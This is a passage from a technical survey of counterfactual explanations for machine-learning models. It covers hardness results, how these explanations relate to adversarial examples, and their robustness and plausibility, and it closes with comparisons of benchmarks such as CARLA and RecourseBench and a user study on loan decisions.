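| Ensemble of trees whose outputs are added | NP-hard |

A single tree is easy because an algorithm can find the closest point in each leaf's box and keep the best. With several trees, it must also choose leaves whose boxes overlap, so combining simple models can make the problem hard even when each model is easy on its own.

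Finding the smallest change that alters a perceptron's decision also becomes NP-complete if a ReLU network must classify the changed input as plausible.

It is harder still to find the smallest set of features that keeps the prediction the same whatever values the other features take. This is a stricter version of the pertinent positive, which only has to work when the other features are at their base values. For a ReLU network, the problem belongs to a class that researchers believe is harder than NP, because even checking one set means considering every possible value of the remaining features. For a perceptron, it can still be solved in polynomial time.

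### No guarantee even for a rough answer

Artelt and colleagues proved that, for some models, even a rough approximation to the best counterfactual is hard to guarantee. Their theorems concern Wachter and colleagues' objective, which is the squared gap between score and target plus a weighted penalty for the change. If P differs from NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a value within a factor of 2^p(n) of the minimum, where n is the size of the model and p is any polynomial. This holds for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, tree ensembles and nearest-neighbour models, all with yes-or-no features.

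The proof uses *3-SAT*, a standard NP-complete problem. It gives a list of conditions such as "A is false, or B is true, or C is false", and the task is to determine whether some choice of values satisfies them all. The argument for a ReLU network goes as follows:

1. Build a network that outputs 0 if its input satisfies every condition and at least M otherwise. Set the target to 0.
2. Suppose there are ten features and the cost is the number of features changed, so it is at most 10. If a solution exists, the best value of the objective is also at most 10.
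3. Suppose an algorithm guarantees a value within a factor of 1,000 of the best. It must then return an input with a value of at most 10,000.
4. Set M to 101. Any input that breaks a condition has a value of at least 101² = 10,201, so the algorithm has to return a real solution.
5. The algorithm would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, which is impossible if P differs from NP.

A larger guaranteed factor only requires a larger M, which is why even an exponential factor doesn't help.

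The proof uses cases where it is hard to find *any* input that reaches the target, and the huge factor comes from missing the target, not from changing too many features. A lender usually has records of approved applicants, any of which is a valid counterfactual to start from. The proof does not cover algorithms that are given such an example. Artelt and colleagues also cite an earlier result about distance alone. For ReLU networks with n neurons, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an L1 change within a factor of roughly ln n of the smallest, again if P differs from NP. With 1,000 neurons, that factor is about seven.

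All these results describe the worst case, which may be a network built to encode a logic puzzle, so they don't show that a typical credit model is hard to explain. The new theorems also assume yes-or-no features, and the question remains largely open for continuous features. Artelt and colleagues suggest looking for reasonably good counterfactuals in most applications, and avoiding hard-to-explain models when the exact smallest change matters.

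### How far heuristics fall short in practice

NP-hard problems can often be solved at useful sizes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) reports that better algorithms and hardware have made solvers for mixed-integer linear programs between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. Khouna and colleagues explained tree ensembles in seconds, even though the problem is NP-hard for that class of models. MACE took twelve hours on a neural network with 20 hidden units, so the same optimism is not yet justified for neural networks.

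In small cases, researchers can also measure how far a heuristic falls short of the optimum. *Counterfactual Profile Perturbations for Recommendation Explanations* (Varasteh, McKinnie and Burke, 2026) defines the counterfactual for a film recommendation as the smallest set of films whose removal from a user's history would make the recommendation fall by ten places. The paper compares exhaustive search with two heuristics. One is a version of LXR, which trains a network to score the films in the history and then removes them in order of score. The other removes the films most similar to the recommended one. The table gives the average number of films removed for two types of recommender.

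| Recommender | Exhaustive search | LXR | Most similar films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 7 | 10 | 9 |
| Variational autoencoder | 7 | 8 | 11 |

Varasteh and colleagues call the results of exhaustive search only slightly smaller than those of the heuristics. The heuristics removed one to four more films than necessary, an excess of 14% to 57%, which is far below the tenfold errors for tree ensembles. But the comparison included only users for whom LXR needed no more than about 20 films, because exhaustive search would have taken too long for the others. It therefore left out the cases where LXR may have done worst.

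Even the smallest possible lists averaged seven films, so better optimisation would not make these explanations short. Varasteh and colleagues expect that people would struggle to follow a list of more than five, though they did not test this.

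## 2019 to 2026: when the smallest change misleads

The smallest change that alters a model's decision may not be informative, even if an exact solver has proved that no smaller one exists. For an image, this change is often a faint pattern across hundreds of pixels, which can make a network label a 3 as a 5 while a person still sees a 3. Security researchers call such an image an *adversarial example*, an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Freiesleben mentions a 3-D-printed turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle.

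Tiny changes can have this effect because they add up. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 784 pixels by 0.1 or −0.1 and adds the results. Changing every pixel by 0.02 in the direction that raises the score raises it by 784 × 0.1 × 0.02 ≈ 1.57, and this change has an L2 size of 0.56. Turning one black pixel fully white has an L2 size of 1 but shifts the score by only 0.1. A search for the smallest L2 change will therefore spread the change evenly across all the pixels.

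Researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples exist. Freiesleben reports that some blame the way small changes to many inputs add up, while others think adversarial examples occur where training data are scarce. A third view is that networks learn patterns that do predict the class but that people don't use. If that is right, an adversarial example is a faithful explanation, because it shows what the network responds to, but a person can learn almost nothing from it.

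### Attacks and counterfactuals compared

Wachter and colleagues had already described an adversarial example as a counterfactual by another name, and CEM took its solver from an attack. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out how close the two are. One of the attacks they studied, DeepFool, approximates the score by a straight line and moves the input to where that line reaches zero:

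δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²,

where f(x) is the score and w is its gradient. For a linear score and squared L2 distance, Wachter and colleagues' objective gives

δ = (s − f(x)) · w / (‖w‖² + λ),

where s is the target score. Here λ is the weight on distance, not on the gap between score and target. With s = 0, the two formulas agree as λ approaches zero.

The refused applicant has a score of −1, and the gradient w of the lender's score is (2, 1), so ‖w‖² is 5. DeepFool therefore adds 0.4 to income and 0.2 to savings, the smallest L2 change. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a hinge loss like CEM's, gives the same answer when the weight on that loss is at least 0.2.

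(The preprint states that the answers coincide at a particular non-zero λ, which would be 1.25 for this lender. This seems to result from a dropped factor of 1/λ. At 1.25, the change is 0.32 in income and 0.16 in savings, and the lender refuses again.)

For curved models, Pawelczyk and colleagues used a linear approximation around the input to derive upper limits on the distance between the two answers. The limits are tighter for inputs near the decision boundary. On real data, they used rank correlation to measure whether an attack and a counterfactual method changed the same features most. A value of 1 means identical rankings. The table shows the average correlations for neural networks, first on bail data and then on census data.

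| Counterfactual method | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool | Attack using a generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 0.93, 0.92 | 0.97, 0.93 | 0.71, 0.74 |
| C-CHVAE, which uses a generative model | 0.67, 0.70 | 0.65, 0.63 | 1.00, 0.98 |

The design of the test favoured this agreement. Every method used L2 distance and could change every feature, including age. Wachter and colleagues had recommended a scaled L1 distance, which often changes just one feature. The two methods in the bottom right of the table also used the same generative model and, with no protected features, had the same objective. The results show that attacks and counterfactual searches find nearly the same changes under the same distance and constraints, but not that a sparse explanation with age held fixed resembles an attack.

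### What separates the two

Wachter and colleagues saw two differences between counterfactual explanations and adversarial attacks. Attacks usually measure distance in a way that favours small changes to many variables, and they often produce inputs that could not occur in reality. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, call the two formally equivalent and reject both distinctions. They argue that a badly chosen distance still yields a counterfactual, and that attacks like the 3D-printed turtle work in the real world. They think the difference lies in what the changed features mean to people, who have a word for income but not for the 407th pixel.

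Freiesleben objects that attackers also target tables of data, where every feature has a meaning, such as the number of pets that a loan applicant declares. Freiesleben proposes two other differences:

- A *counterfactual* must be as close to the original as any input with a different prediction. An *adversarial example* only has to be within some chosen distance ε.
- The model must misclassify an adversarial example. It may classify a counterfactual correctly or incorrectly.

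The argument for the second difference rests on a hypothetical classifier that is always right. Counterfactuals would still exist, such as the image of a 9 that is closest to a given 3, but adversarial examples would not, because nothing could fool the classifier.

Misclassification is the more convincing of the two differences, because it doesn't depend on what anyone intends to do with the input. But it is often impossible to check. The lender would approve the refused applicant if they had 0.4 more income and 0.2 more savings, but that would be a mistake only if this hypothetical person didn't repay the loan. Freiesleben acknowledges that true labels can be expensive or unknown, and suggests a causal model might replace them. For example, the number of pets doesn't affect repayment, so a decision that changes with it is suspect even without a label.

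Requiring maximal closeness keeps unnecessary changes out of an explanation. Suppose an explanation raises a woman's income by enough for approval and also changes her sex. She might conclude that her sex had counted against her, even if the model doesn't use it. The closest counterfactual would leave her sex unchanged. As a definition, though, the requirement is too strict for common usage, because it would exclude most results of heuristic searches and the less close alternatives that DiCE and Wachter and colleagues offer by design. Freiesleben also considers maximal closeness the less important difference.

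### Counterfactuals with no link to the data

A model can also assign the desired class to a small region that contains no real example of that class. A random forest may do this where the splits of several trees happen to overlap. A counterfactual in such a region is valid and may be very close to the original input, but it reflects a quirk of the model that the training data don't support.

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call a counterfactual *justified* if a continuous path connects it to a training example that the model correctly puts in the same class, without crossing a decision boundary. Nobody can check every point on a path through a model that only answers queries, so they accept a chain of points in that class, each within a small distance ε of the next. Their test for such pockets around an input works as follows:

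1. Find the nearest training example that the model correctly puts in another class. Draw a ball around the input that just reaches it.
2. Sample many points in the ball, query the model and keep those in that example's class.
3. Link every pair of kept points that are within ε of each other. Any point with a chain to the real example is justified.
4. If some groups remain unconnected, sample in wider and wider shells, adding the next nearest real examples. A group that never connects to any of them is unjustified.

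They applied the test to random forests with 200 trees and to one *support vector classifier*, which can also draw curved boundaries. They then ran three search methods on the inputs for which over a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. The methods were Growing Spheres; HCLS, which looks for the most confident prediction within a fixed distance; and LORE, which changes as few features as possible.

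| Data and classifier | Inputs with an unjustified region nearby | Justified results on high-risk inputs: HCLS, Growing Spheres, LORE |
|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, forest | 41% | 63%, 63%, 70% |
| Half-moons (artificial), forest | 37% | 83%, 67%, 83% |
| Boston house prices, forest | 63% | 86%, 84%, 100% |
| Boston house prices, support vector | 29% | 95%, 93%, 100% |
| Reoffending, forest | 81% | 94%, 94%, 98% |

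The pockets were common but often small. On the reoffending data, they took up 27% of the nearby region in the other class on average, and even on the high-risk inputs, only 6% of Growing Spheres' results were unjustified. The 81% is therefore the share of people who could get an unjustified explanation, and far fewer would actually get one. Growing Spheres, which looks for the closest point, did no better than the other two methods on any data set. This fits Laugel and colleagues' suggestion that going further from the input makes it easier to avoid the pockets.

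Justification is also a weak requirement. The lender's approvals all lie on one side of a straight line, so every counterfactual, even one with an income 100 standard deviations above average and savings 150 below, connects to every approved applicant. The connecting path can be any length. Laugel and colleagues mention early experiments suggesting that adversarial examples are justified too, so passing the test does not rule them out.

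### When the applicant or the model changes slightly

People need time to act on advice. Freiesleben describes an applicant who takes five years to reach the required salary, but the bank then refuses her because of her age. *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mishra, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) reviews how explanations respond to small changes in the input, the model and the explanation method's settings. Counterfactuals can be unstable in all three cases, and a developer can train a model so that its counterfactuals mislead people.

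Suppose a second lender offers small loans of up to £5,000 and secured loans of £15,000 or more, and refuses every request in between. For someone who asks for £9,900, the closest counterfactual is a request for £5,000. For someone who asks for £10,100, it is a request for £15,000. A £200 difference in the input changes the recommended loan by £10,000.

Better algorithms can't always remove such jumps. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023) proved this in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

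- The method gives one list of numbers, φ(x), for each input x. A counterfactual fits this description if φ(x) is the change from the original.
- If a change within the person's reach, say of size δ at most, would give a good enough outcome, φ(x) must point in the direction of such a change. They call this *recourse sensitivity*.
- φ must be continuous, so that it never jumps between neighbouring inputs. This is their definition of robustness.

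The theorem is that for some continuous models, no method satisfies both recourse sensitivity and robustness. The second lender's rule shows why. It is continuous if the score is the distance between the request and £10,000, minus £5,000. Suppose applicants can change their request by up to £6,000. Someone who asks for £8,000 can only reach the small loans, so φ must be negative. Someone who asks for £12,000 can only reach the secured loans, so φ must be positive. A continuous φ must be zero somewhere between these two requests, but everyone in that range can reach at least one kind of loan, so φ must not be zero for any of them.

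The theorem doesn't assume that explanations give the smallest change, so allowing larger changes doesn't avoid it. But it doesn't apply to every model. For the original lender, an explanation that always points towards two parts income and one part savings is both robust and recourse sensitive. Fokkema and colleagues suggest giving people a set of explanations instead of one. For example, the second lender could tell everyone about both kinds of loan.

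Retraining causes a different problem, because the smallest change puts a person exactly on the boundary. Suppose the refused applicant raises income to 0.9 and savings to 1.2, but the original lender's threshold has meanwhile risen from 3 to 3.05. The new score is −0.05, so the lender refuses again. If retraining is as likely to raise the threshold as to lower it, advice that just reaches the boundary will fail half the time.

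Mishra and colleagues describe a method, ROAR, that accounts for this. At each step, it finds the most damaging change to the model within a set limit, then adjusts the counterfactual to work better on that changed model. Suppose retraining can move the lender's three numbers (2, 1 and −3) by a total L2 distance of 0.1. To be protected against retraining, the applicant then needs a change of about 0.53 instead of 0.45, which is about 19% larger. The survey also reports that when a developer retrains on the same data, counterfactuals that resemble real data are more likely to remain valid.

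### Paths through dense data

Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2020) built this resemblance into the search in *FACE*. Their method connects nearby examples in the data to form a graph. It weights each connection by its length multiplied by a penalty that grows where data are scarce. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds the path with the lowest total weight to an example that the model confidently puts in the desired class and that has enough similar examples around it.

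Suppose the length of each step is divided by the density of the data around it. A direct step of 0.5 through a region with a density of 0.1 then has a weighted length of 5, while two steps of 0.4 through a region with a density of 0.5 have a total weighted length of 1.6. FACE takes the second route, although it is longer before weighting, and the examples along it can serve as intermediate goals.

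Poyiadzi and colleagues demonstrated the method on artificial data and handwritten digits. The method always ends at a real example, which is justified by definition if the model classifies it correctly. But it needs access to the data, and the change is usually larger than needed to alter the decision. It may also reveal another customer's record, which Wachter and colleagues meant their proposal to avoid.

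### Searching with a generative model

Real examples are too far apart to provide useful paths between photographs. A generative model can fill the gaps. It turns a short list of numbers, called a *latent code*, into a realistic input, so a search can change the code instead of the pixels. REVISE, from 2019, uses a variational autoencoder in this way. It minimises

d(x, g(z)) + λ · loss(f(g(z)), y′),

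where z is the code, g(z) is the input it generates and y′ is the desired class. This is Wachter and colleagues' objective, restricted to inputs that the generative model can produce.

Later methods use stronger generative models. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, 2023) passes an attack through a *diffusion model*, which has learned to remove noise from images. This filters out the faint speckle and leaves changes that a person can recognise. The method works whether or not the classifier resists attacks, and the paper reports better explanations than competing methods on several image sets. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker) offers a framework that can adopt new generative models as they appear.

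Even so, realistic images can be adversarial. A generative model may be able to produce a realistic image of a cat that the classifier labels a dog, and a search that moves only a short distance will often stop there. The third attack in Pawelczyk and colleagues' comparison deliberately searches for such images.

### Realism that the classifier never used

A more basic objection to these methods is that they can hide a classifier's faults. A digit classifier might recognise a 7 by one pixel that happens to be bright in most 7s and dark in most 1s. The smallest change that makes it read a 1 as a 7 would brighten that pixel and expose the fault. A generative model that only produces realistic digits can't brighten the pixel without drawing the whole top stroke of a 7. The explanation then suggests that the classifier recognises the stroke, when it ignores almost all of it.

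The prototype method has a similar problem, since the data largely determine the direction of its search. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, point out that a method can generate plausible counterfactuals even for models highly vulnerable to implausible ones. A developer who sees only the plausible ones would have no reason to distrust such a model.

Undoing the change one part at a time would reveal the single pixel, but a real network may rely on a faint pattern across the whole image, which is much harder to isolate.

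### Plausibility from the classifier itself

ECCCo, a 2024 method from Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, therefore takes its standard of plausibility from the classifier. It treats the classifier's score as information about which inputs are typical of a class. The *energy* of an input x for class y is

E(x, y) = −(the model's score for y at x),

so low energy means that, by the model's own scores, the input is a typical member of the class. ECCCo adds the counterfactual's energy to the usual penalties for distance and for missing the desired class. The original version also penalised uncertain predictions, but its developers found that fidelity depended mainly on the energy term.

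The explanations are plausible only if the classifier has learned what real members of the class look like. Altmeyer and colleagues report that the method worked well for groups of networks that average their predictions and for *joint energy-based models*, classifiers that also learn to generate data. For other models, an implausible explanation is a useful warning that the classifier may not have learned what real members look like.

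That warning clearly applies to the lender. The energy of approval is −(2a + b − 3), which keeps falling as income and savings rise, so minimising the energy term alone would increase both without limit. The result is faithful, since the lender's rule contains no information about what a typical approved applicant looks like, but it doesn't help someone who wants a loan.

### Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics

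Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, returned to generative models in January 2026 but changed how the search measures distance. They use the internal features of a second network that its developers trained to resist attacks. In such a network, faint speckle causes little change, while a different ear or snout causes a lot. Their method, PCG, looks for a *geodesic*, the shortest path between two images under this distance. It works in two phases:

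1. Take the original photograph and any real image from the desired class, and place a chain of latent codes between them. Keep both ends fixed and adjust the codes in between until the images change as smoothly as possible.
2. Release the far end. Pull it towards the original while a second term, whose weight gradually rises, keeps it in the desired class. At intervals, cut the path at the closest point that already has the desired class and continue from there.

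To measure smoothness, PCG adds up the squared change in the second network's features between neighbouring images:

E = ½ Σᵢ Σₖ (wₖ/δt) · ‖hₖ(g(zᵢ₊₁)) − hₖ(g(zᵢ))‖².

Here hₖ gives the features at layer k, wₖ adjusts for the layer's size, and δt is one divided by the number of steps. Squaring discourages jumps because one change of size 1 adds 1 to the sum, while ten changes of size 0.1 add 0.1 in total.

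The table compares PCG with REVISE and RSGD-C on animal photographs. RSGD-C is an earlier method that measures distance using an ordinary classifier's features. FID measures how far a set of images is from real ones, and robust FID does the same with an attack-resistant network. The semantic margin is positive when the images lie among real examples of the desired class.

| Method | FID | Robust FID | Semantic margin | Class changed |
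|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 18.5 | 50.1 | −0.48 | 98% |
| RSGD-C | 12.7 | 28.3 | 0.05 | 94% |
| PCG | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.74 | 95% |

REVISE changed the predicted class most often, but most of its images did not resemble the new class. It also made smaller L2 changes to the pixels than PCG did (0.73 against 1.14), so the image closest to the original in pixels was not the most meaningful one. The results were similar for faces and plant leaves.

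Several of the measures favour PCG because they rely on attack-resistant features, as PCG does. Zaher and colleagues reduced this advantage by measuring distances with a different attack-resistant network, and PCG also scored best on ordinary FID. The method needs a lot of computing time, since training each of their own image generators took about 140 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

The objection about borrowed realism still applies to PCG. The realism comes from the generator, the second network and the real image at the far end of the path, while the classifier mainly determines where the path may stop. PCG would probably still produce a convincing 7 for the one-pixel classifier. Most of the reported measures evaluate the images, and few evaluate what the classifier used to make its decision.

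### Training the model to have plausible counterfactuals

Altmeyer and colleagues' 2026 method, also from January, changes the classifier instead of the search. Counterfactual Training repeats these steps while the model is learning:

1. Choose some training examples, a different target class for each, and a real example of that class.
2. Use gradients to search for a counterfactual for each example on the current model.
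3. Save the finished counterfactuals. Also save an unfinished version of each, from before any feature had changed by more than a small amount ε.
4. Update the model's weights to reduce a combined loss.

Leaving out a term that keeps the energies from growing too large, the loss is

classification loss + λ₁ · [E(x⁺, y⁺) − E(x′, y⁺)] + λ₂ · (loss on the unfinished versions),

where x⁺ is the real example of target class y⁺ and x′ is the finished counterfactual. The middle term raises the model's score for real members of the class and lowers it for counterfactuals. As the counterfactuals become more realistic, the two effects cancel out. The last term trains the model to keep the original label after a tiny change, which is a standard defence against attacks. Altmeyer and colleagues thus separate attacks from counterfactuals by the size of the change, where Freiesleben uses misclassification.

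Users can also protect features such as age. Training then ignores implausibility in those features, so the model should come to rely more on the others.

The table compares the method with ordinary training of the same kind of network. Implausibility is the average L1 distance from the counterfactual to real members of the desired class. Cost is the L1 size of the change when protected features must stay fixed.

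| Data | Implausibility | Cost | Validity: ordinary, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | no clear change | no clear change | 0.99, 0.68 |
| California housing | −11% | −44% | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Credit-card defaults | −10% | +18% | 1.00, 0.72 |
| Give Me Some Credit (loans) | −11% | −66% | 1.00, 0.94 |
| Handwritten digits | −6% | +35% | 1.00, 1.00 |

These improvements are far smaller than the paper's headline figure of up to 90%, which comes from an artificial data set of concentric circles and a different measure of implausibility. The paper measured implausibility only for valid counterfactuals. On the credit-card data, the search failed for 28% of inputs after the new training, so the two averages may cover different people. Altmeyer and colleagues reply that longer searches would succeed more often, and that the training deliberately removes implausible solutions that require only small changes.

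The gains in resistance to attacks were clearer. As attacks grew stronger, the accuracy of some ordinary networks fell almost to zero, while the new ones stayed much more accurate. Accuracy on unaltered data stayed about the same except on Give Me Some Credit, where it fell substantially. Protecting age reduced the model's sensitivity to age from 0.20 to zero on the credit-card data, but increased it from 0.16 to 0.71 on Give Me Some Credit. Even when protection works, a model can use other features that reveal a person's age.

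With Counterfactual Training, the final explanation can come from the classifier alone, so its realism largely doesn't depend on a separate generative model. But only someone who can retrain the model can use the method, and it can't explain a past refusal, because the retrained model did not make that decision.

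## 2021 to 2026: benchmarks and tests with people

Researchers had run user tests on only 21 of 100 methods for generating counterfactuals published by 2021. Seven of the papers on these methods compared one method with another in a study with people, and 60 reported no comparison with other methods. Most of what was known about a method therefore came from the people who had built it. Since then, researchers have built benchmarks that run many methods on the same models and data. They have also run more tests with people, and the results do not always match the benchmark scores.

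### CARLA: eleven methods on the same models

*CARLA* ran 11 methods on census, credit and reoffending data. It used each method to explain a logistic regression (a linear model) and a small neural network, if the method could handle both. The benchmark also listed features that should stay fixed, such as age, sex and race in the census data, and counted how often each method changed them. The table gives some results for the neural network on census data. "Support" again means the share of the five nearest data points that receive the same prediction as the counterfactual.

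| Method | Success | Support | Redundant changes | Fixed features changed | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LIME | 28% | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 1.59 |
| DiCE | 100% | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Growing Spheres | 100% | 0.30 | 3.77 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Wachter and colleagues | 50% | 0.23 | 4.45 | 0.83 | 15.72 |
| CLUE | 100% | 0.82 | 8.05 | 1.28 | 2.70 |
| FACE | 99% | 0.65 | 5.19 | 1.45 | 4.36 |
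| REVISE | 100% | 0.20 | 8.65 | 1.33 | 8.33 |

CLUE uses a generative model to search for inputs that the classifier labels with high confidence. It had the best support but made about eight unnecessary changes per explanation. Growing Spheres was fastest, and DiCE did fairly well on all measures. No method was best on all of them, on this data set or the others.

The results for AR-LIME show how poorly a search can do when it relies on a surrogate model. AR-LIME fits LIME's linear surrogate to the network, then uses an integer program to find the smallest change that would flip the surrogate's decision. The network changed its own decision only 28% of the time on the census data and 7% on the credit data. The surrogate is not the only cause of failure, because the integer program succeeded only 52% and 39% of the time on the logistic regression, where it needs no surrogate.

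The performance of Wachter and colleagues' method depended heavily on the model. It failed for half of the people and took 15.72 seconds when it explained the census network, but it succeeded every time and took 0.03 seconds on the logistic regression.

CARLA's version of Growing Spheres took a hundredth of a second, so it must have searched far more coarsely than the original experiments, whose settings require ten million queries per unit of distance. CARLA's description of the method also leaves out the final step, which undoes unnecessary changes, and this may explain why almost four redundant changes remained. A benchmark therefore compares particular implementations, which may differ from the published methods.

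### A tree, a forest and a neural network

Moreira, Chou and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Algorithms for XAI*, asked whether the type of model affects its counterfactuals. The paper is an early version of a benchmark that *ACM Computing Surveys* published in 2025. They ran four methods on a decision tree, a random forest and a neural network, using five data sets. For each combination, they explained each of 20 inputs five times. The table gives the results for the breast tumour data set, which has 30 features. Where a cell has three numbers, they are for the tree, the forest and the network, in that order.

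| Method | L1 distance | Runs that found a counterfactual | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 0.94, 3.13, 1.35 | 100% | 0.03, 0.13, 0.01 |
| Growing Spheres | 0.13, 0.73, 1.04 | 100% | 0.13, 0.63, 4.45 |
| Prototype method | 9.83, 9.83, 9.83 | 25% | 24.7, 254.7, 81.6 |
| Wachter and colleagues | 24.84, 24.84, 24.84 | 75% | 2.1, 63.7, 16.8 |

Moreira and colleagues concluded that the type of model makes no significant difference, but the table does not support this. With Growing Spheres, the distance needed to change the decision was eight times as large for the network as for the tree. The prototype method and Wachter and colleagues' method did each give the same distance, to two decimal places, for all three models, but such a close match is hard to explain if the searches were responding to different models. A fault in the set-up seems more likely.

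The paper also advises against Wachter and colleagues' method because, it argues, minimising distance alone gives poor explanations. But on the neural network, that method's counterfactuals were 24 times as far away as those from Growing Spheres. The method therefore failed to find the closest counterfactuals, and its results give little evidence about whether those would have been good explanations.

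Moreira and colleagues rated DiCE best overall because it met their criterion of plausibility. They call a method plausible if it can leave sensitive features such as sex and race unchanged, which is different from producing counterfactuals that resemble real data. They are right, however, about the limits of distance. They cite a counterfactual in which a woman would need to have had 50 pregnancies for a model to predict diabetes, and no measure of distance would show that this is absurd.

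### When the measure matches the method

Furman and colleagues ran a much larger benchmark, with 14 methods and 18 data sets. They split each data set five ways, trained new models for each split and tested every method on the same models. Most of the methods that explain single decisions achieved perfect validity, so comparisons now depend mainly on the other measures.

Furman and colleagues measure a counterfactual's plausibility by its probability under a *normalising flow*, a type of generative model that can compute the probability of any input. One of the competing methods, PPCEF, uses a flow to guide its search, and they chose their particular flow because of tests in the paper that introduced PPCEF. A high plausibility score for PPCEF therefore partly shows that it succeeded in optimising what the benchmark measures. The same applies to sparsity scores for methods that penalise the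 number of changes.

They also averaged the published results over logistic regression and neural networks. This makes the ranking less dependent on one model, but it would hide a failure that affected only one of them, like the one CARLA found with Wachter and colleagues' method.

The problem is worse when a method's developers run the comparison. *PAR* (2026) reports that its method was among the fastest at generating counterfactuals on three data sets. But the paper measured the plausibility of its own counterfactuals after grouping the features into ranges, and that of its competitors' counterfactuals on the original features. The two scores come from different models of the data, so they are not strictly comparable. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) compares eight algorithms on 140 data sets and ranks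 its own, DANCE, first for plausibility. The reported running times exclude building a graph of relationships between features, which DANCE needs before its first explanation and can reuse for later ones.

Both papers nonetheless report drawbacks of their own methods. PAR's counterfactuals were less sparse and further from the original than some competitors', and the paper states that greater plausibility often requires a larger change. The DANCE paper found that more plausible counterfactuals are often less diverse, because closely related features cannot vary freely. These findings are more convincing than the rankings, since the developers had no obvious reason to want them.

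### Measures of plausibility that disagree

A benchmark of image methods shows how much a ranking can depend on the choice of measure. In *Does Target Class Matter?*, Kareem, Bosman and colleagues (2026) tested five methods on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. They applied the methods to nine types of neural network and tried to move each image into every other class. The table shows the results for four of the methods on digits.

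| Method | Success | L2 distance | IM1 | Similarity to target class | Moran's I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues (Alibi) | 61% | 5.4 | 1.60 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Prototype method (Alibi) | 67% | 23.7 | 1.08 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| C-Min-Edit | 69% | 15.7 | 3.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| PIECE | 27% | 15.5 | 3.03 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

C-Min-Edit and PIECE both search the latent codes of a generative model. PIECE also looks for features of the original that would be unusual in the target class. The last three columns are meant to measure plausibility. Lower is better for IM1, the autoencoder score introduced with the prototype method, and higher is better for the other two.

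*Moran's I* measures whether neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness. It multiplies each pixel's difference from the image's average brightness by its neighbour's difference, averages these products over all neighbouring pairs and divides by the variance. Smooth shapes score close to 1, random speckle scores about 0, and a pattern in which neighbours are always opposites scores −1. Kareem and colleagues show a 7 that the prototype method turned into a 3. The original scored 0.72. The counterfactual scored 0.45, mainly because of a chequerboard pattern in one corner.

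The prototype method was best on IM1 and worst on the other two measures. It had an advantage on IM1 because its search penalises poor reconstruction by an autoencoder, and IM1 also measures reconstruction by autoencoders. Across nearly 23,000 counterfactuals for digits, the rank correlation between IM1 and similarity to the target class was 0.01. If both measured plausibility well, the correlation should have been strongly negative.

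Moran's I is also limited, because an image that barely changes keeps almost the same score. This probably explains why Wachter and colleagues' method did well on it. The score can rule out some bad images, but it can't show that a 7 has become a good 3.

Success also depended heavily on the target class. PIECE turned a 4 into a 9 in 57% of attempts but a 7 into a 6 in only 9%. Overall, it reached the requested class 27% of the time, but for 79% of images it could reach at least one other class. The same algorithm can therefore have a much higher success rate in a paper that lets each method choose an easy target than in one that sets the target.

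Many of these failures were timeouts, so a longer limit would remove some of them. The methods also explained slightly different networks, because some needed models in one software framework and some in another. On the photographs, the accuracy of networks meant to match differed by up to five percentage points.

### Checking that the code does what the paper promised

In *RecourseBench*, Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026) address the doubt about implementations. They compare 27 methods on four data sets and four models. Before comparing a method, they list the main claims in its original paper and test whether their version of the code reproduces them. They leave out mathematical proofs, which an experiment can't reproduce.

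They sort these checks by whether the original code and data are available. Rerunning the original code on the original data tests whether the result is reproducible. Running new code on the original data tests whether the result depends on details of the first implementation, and running the original code on new data tests whether it holds for other data. If both the code and data are new, a different result is harder to interpret.

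To compare numbers, they use a version of the coefficient of variation that corrects for small samples,

CV* = (1 + 1/4n) · s*/|m|,

where n is the number of results, m is their mean and s* is their standard deviation, corrected for bias. Suppose a paper reports an average of 2.0 changed features and a rerun gives 2.4. CV* is then about 0.18, while identical results would give 0. This replaces a simple verdict of "reproduced" or "not reproduced" with a measure of how far apart the results are.

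Such checks could settle cases like the prototype method's IM1 score on tumours, which Schut and colleagues could not reproduce. They can't show whether the original claim was worth making, because a method's sparsity score can be perfectly reproducible even if nobody finds its explanations useful.

### Can people use the explanations?

Forrest, Sripada and colleagues (2021), in *Are Contrastive Explanations Useful?*, gave people a task similar to the refused applicant's. They trained a neural network on Lending Club's loan records and recruited participants online. Each person had to edit three refused applications so that the network would approve them, while changing as little as possible.

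Some participants saw one or three counterfactuals, either from DiCE or from an evolutionary search modelled on the immune system. Others saw feature weights from LIME and SHAP, as a bar chart or as text. A control group saw only the application. Participants made 300 attempts, apparently from about 100 people. They also rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the explanation was satisfying. Where the table gives two ratings, the first is for the evolutionary search and the second for DiCE.

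| Explanation | Attempts | Approved | Satisfying |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 67% | 3.47 |
| Feature weights, bar chart | 63 | 65% | 4.00 |
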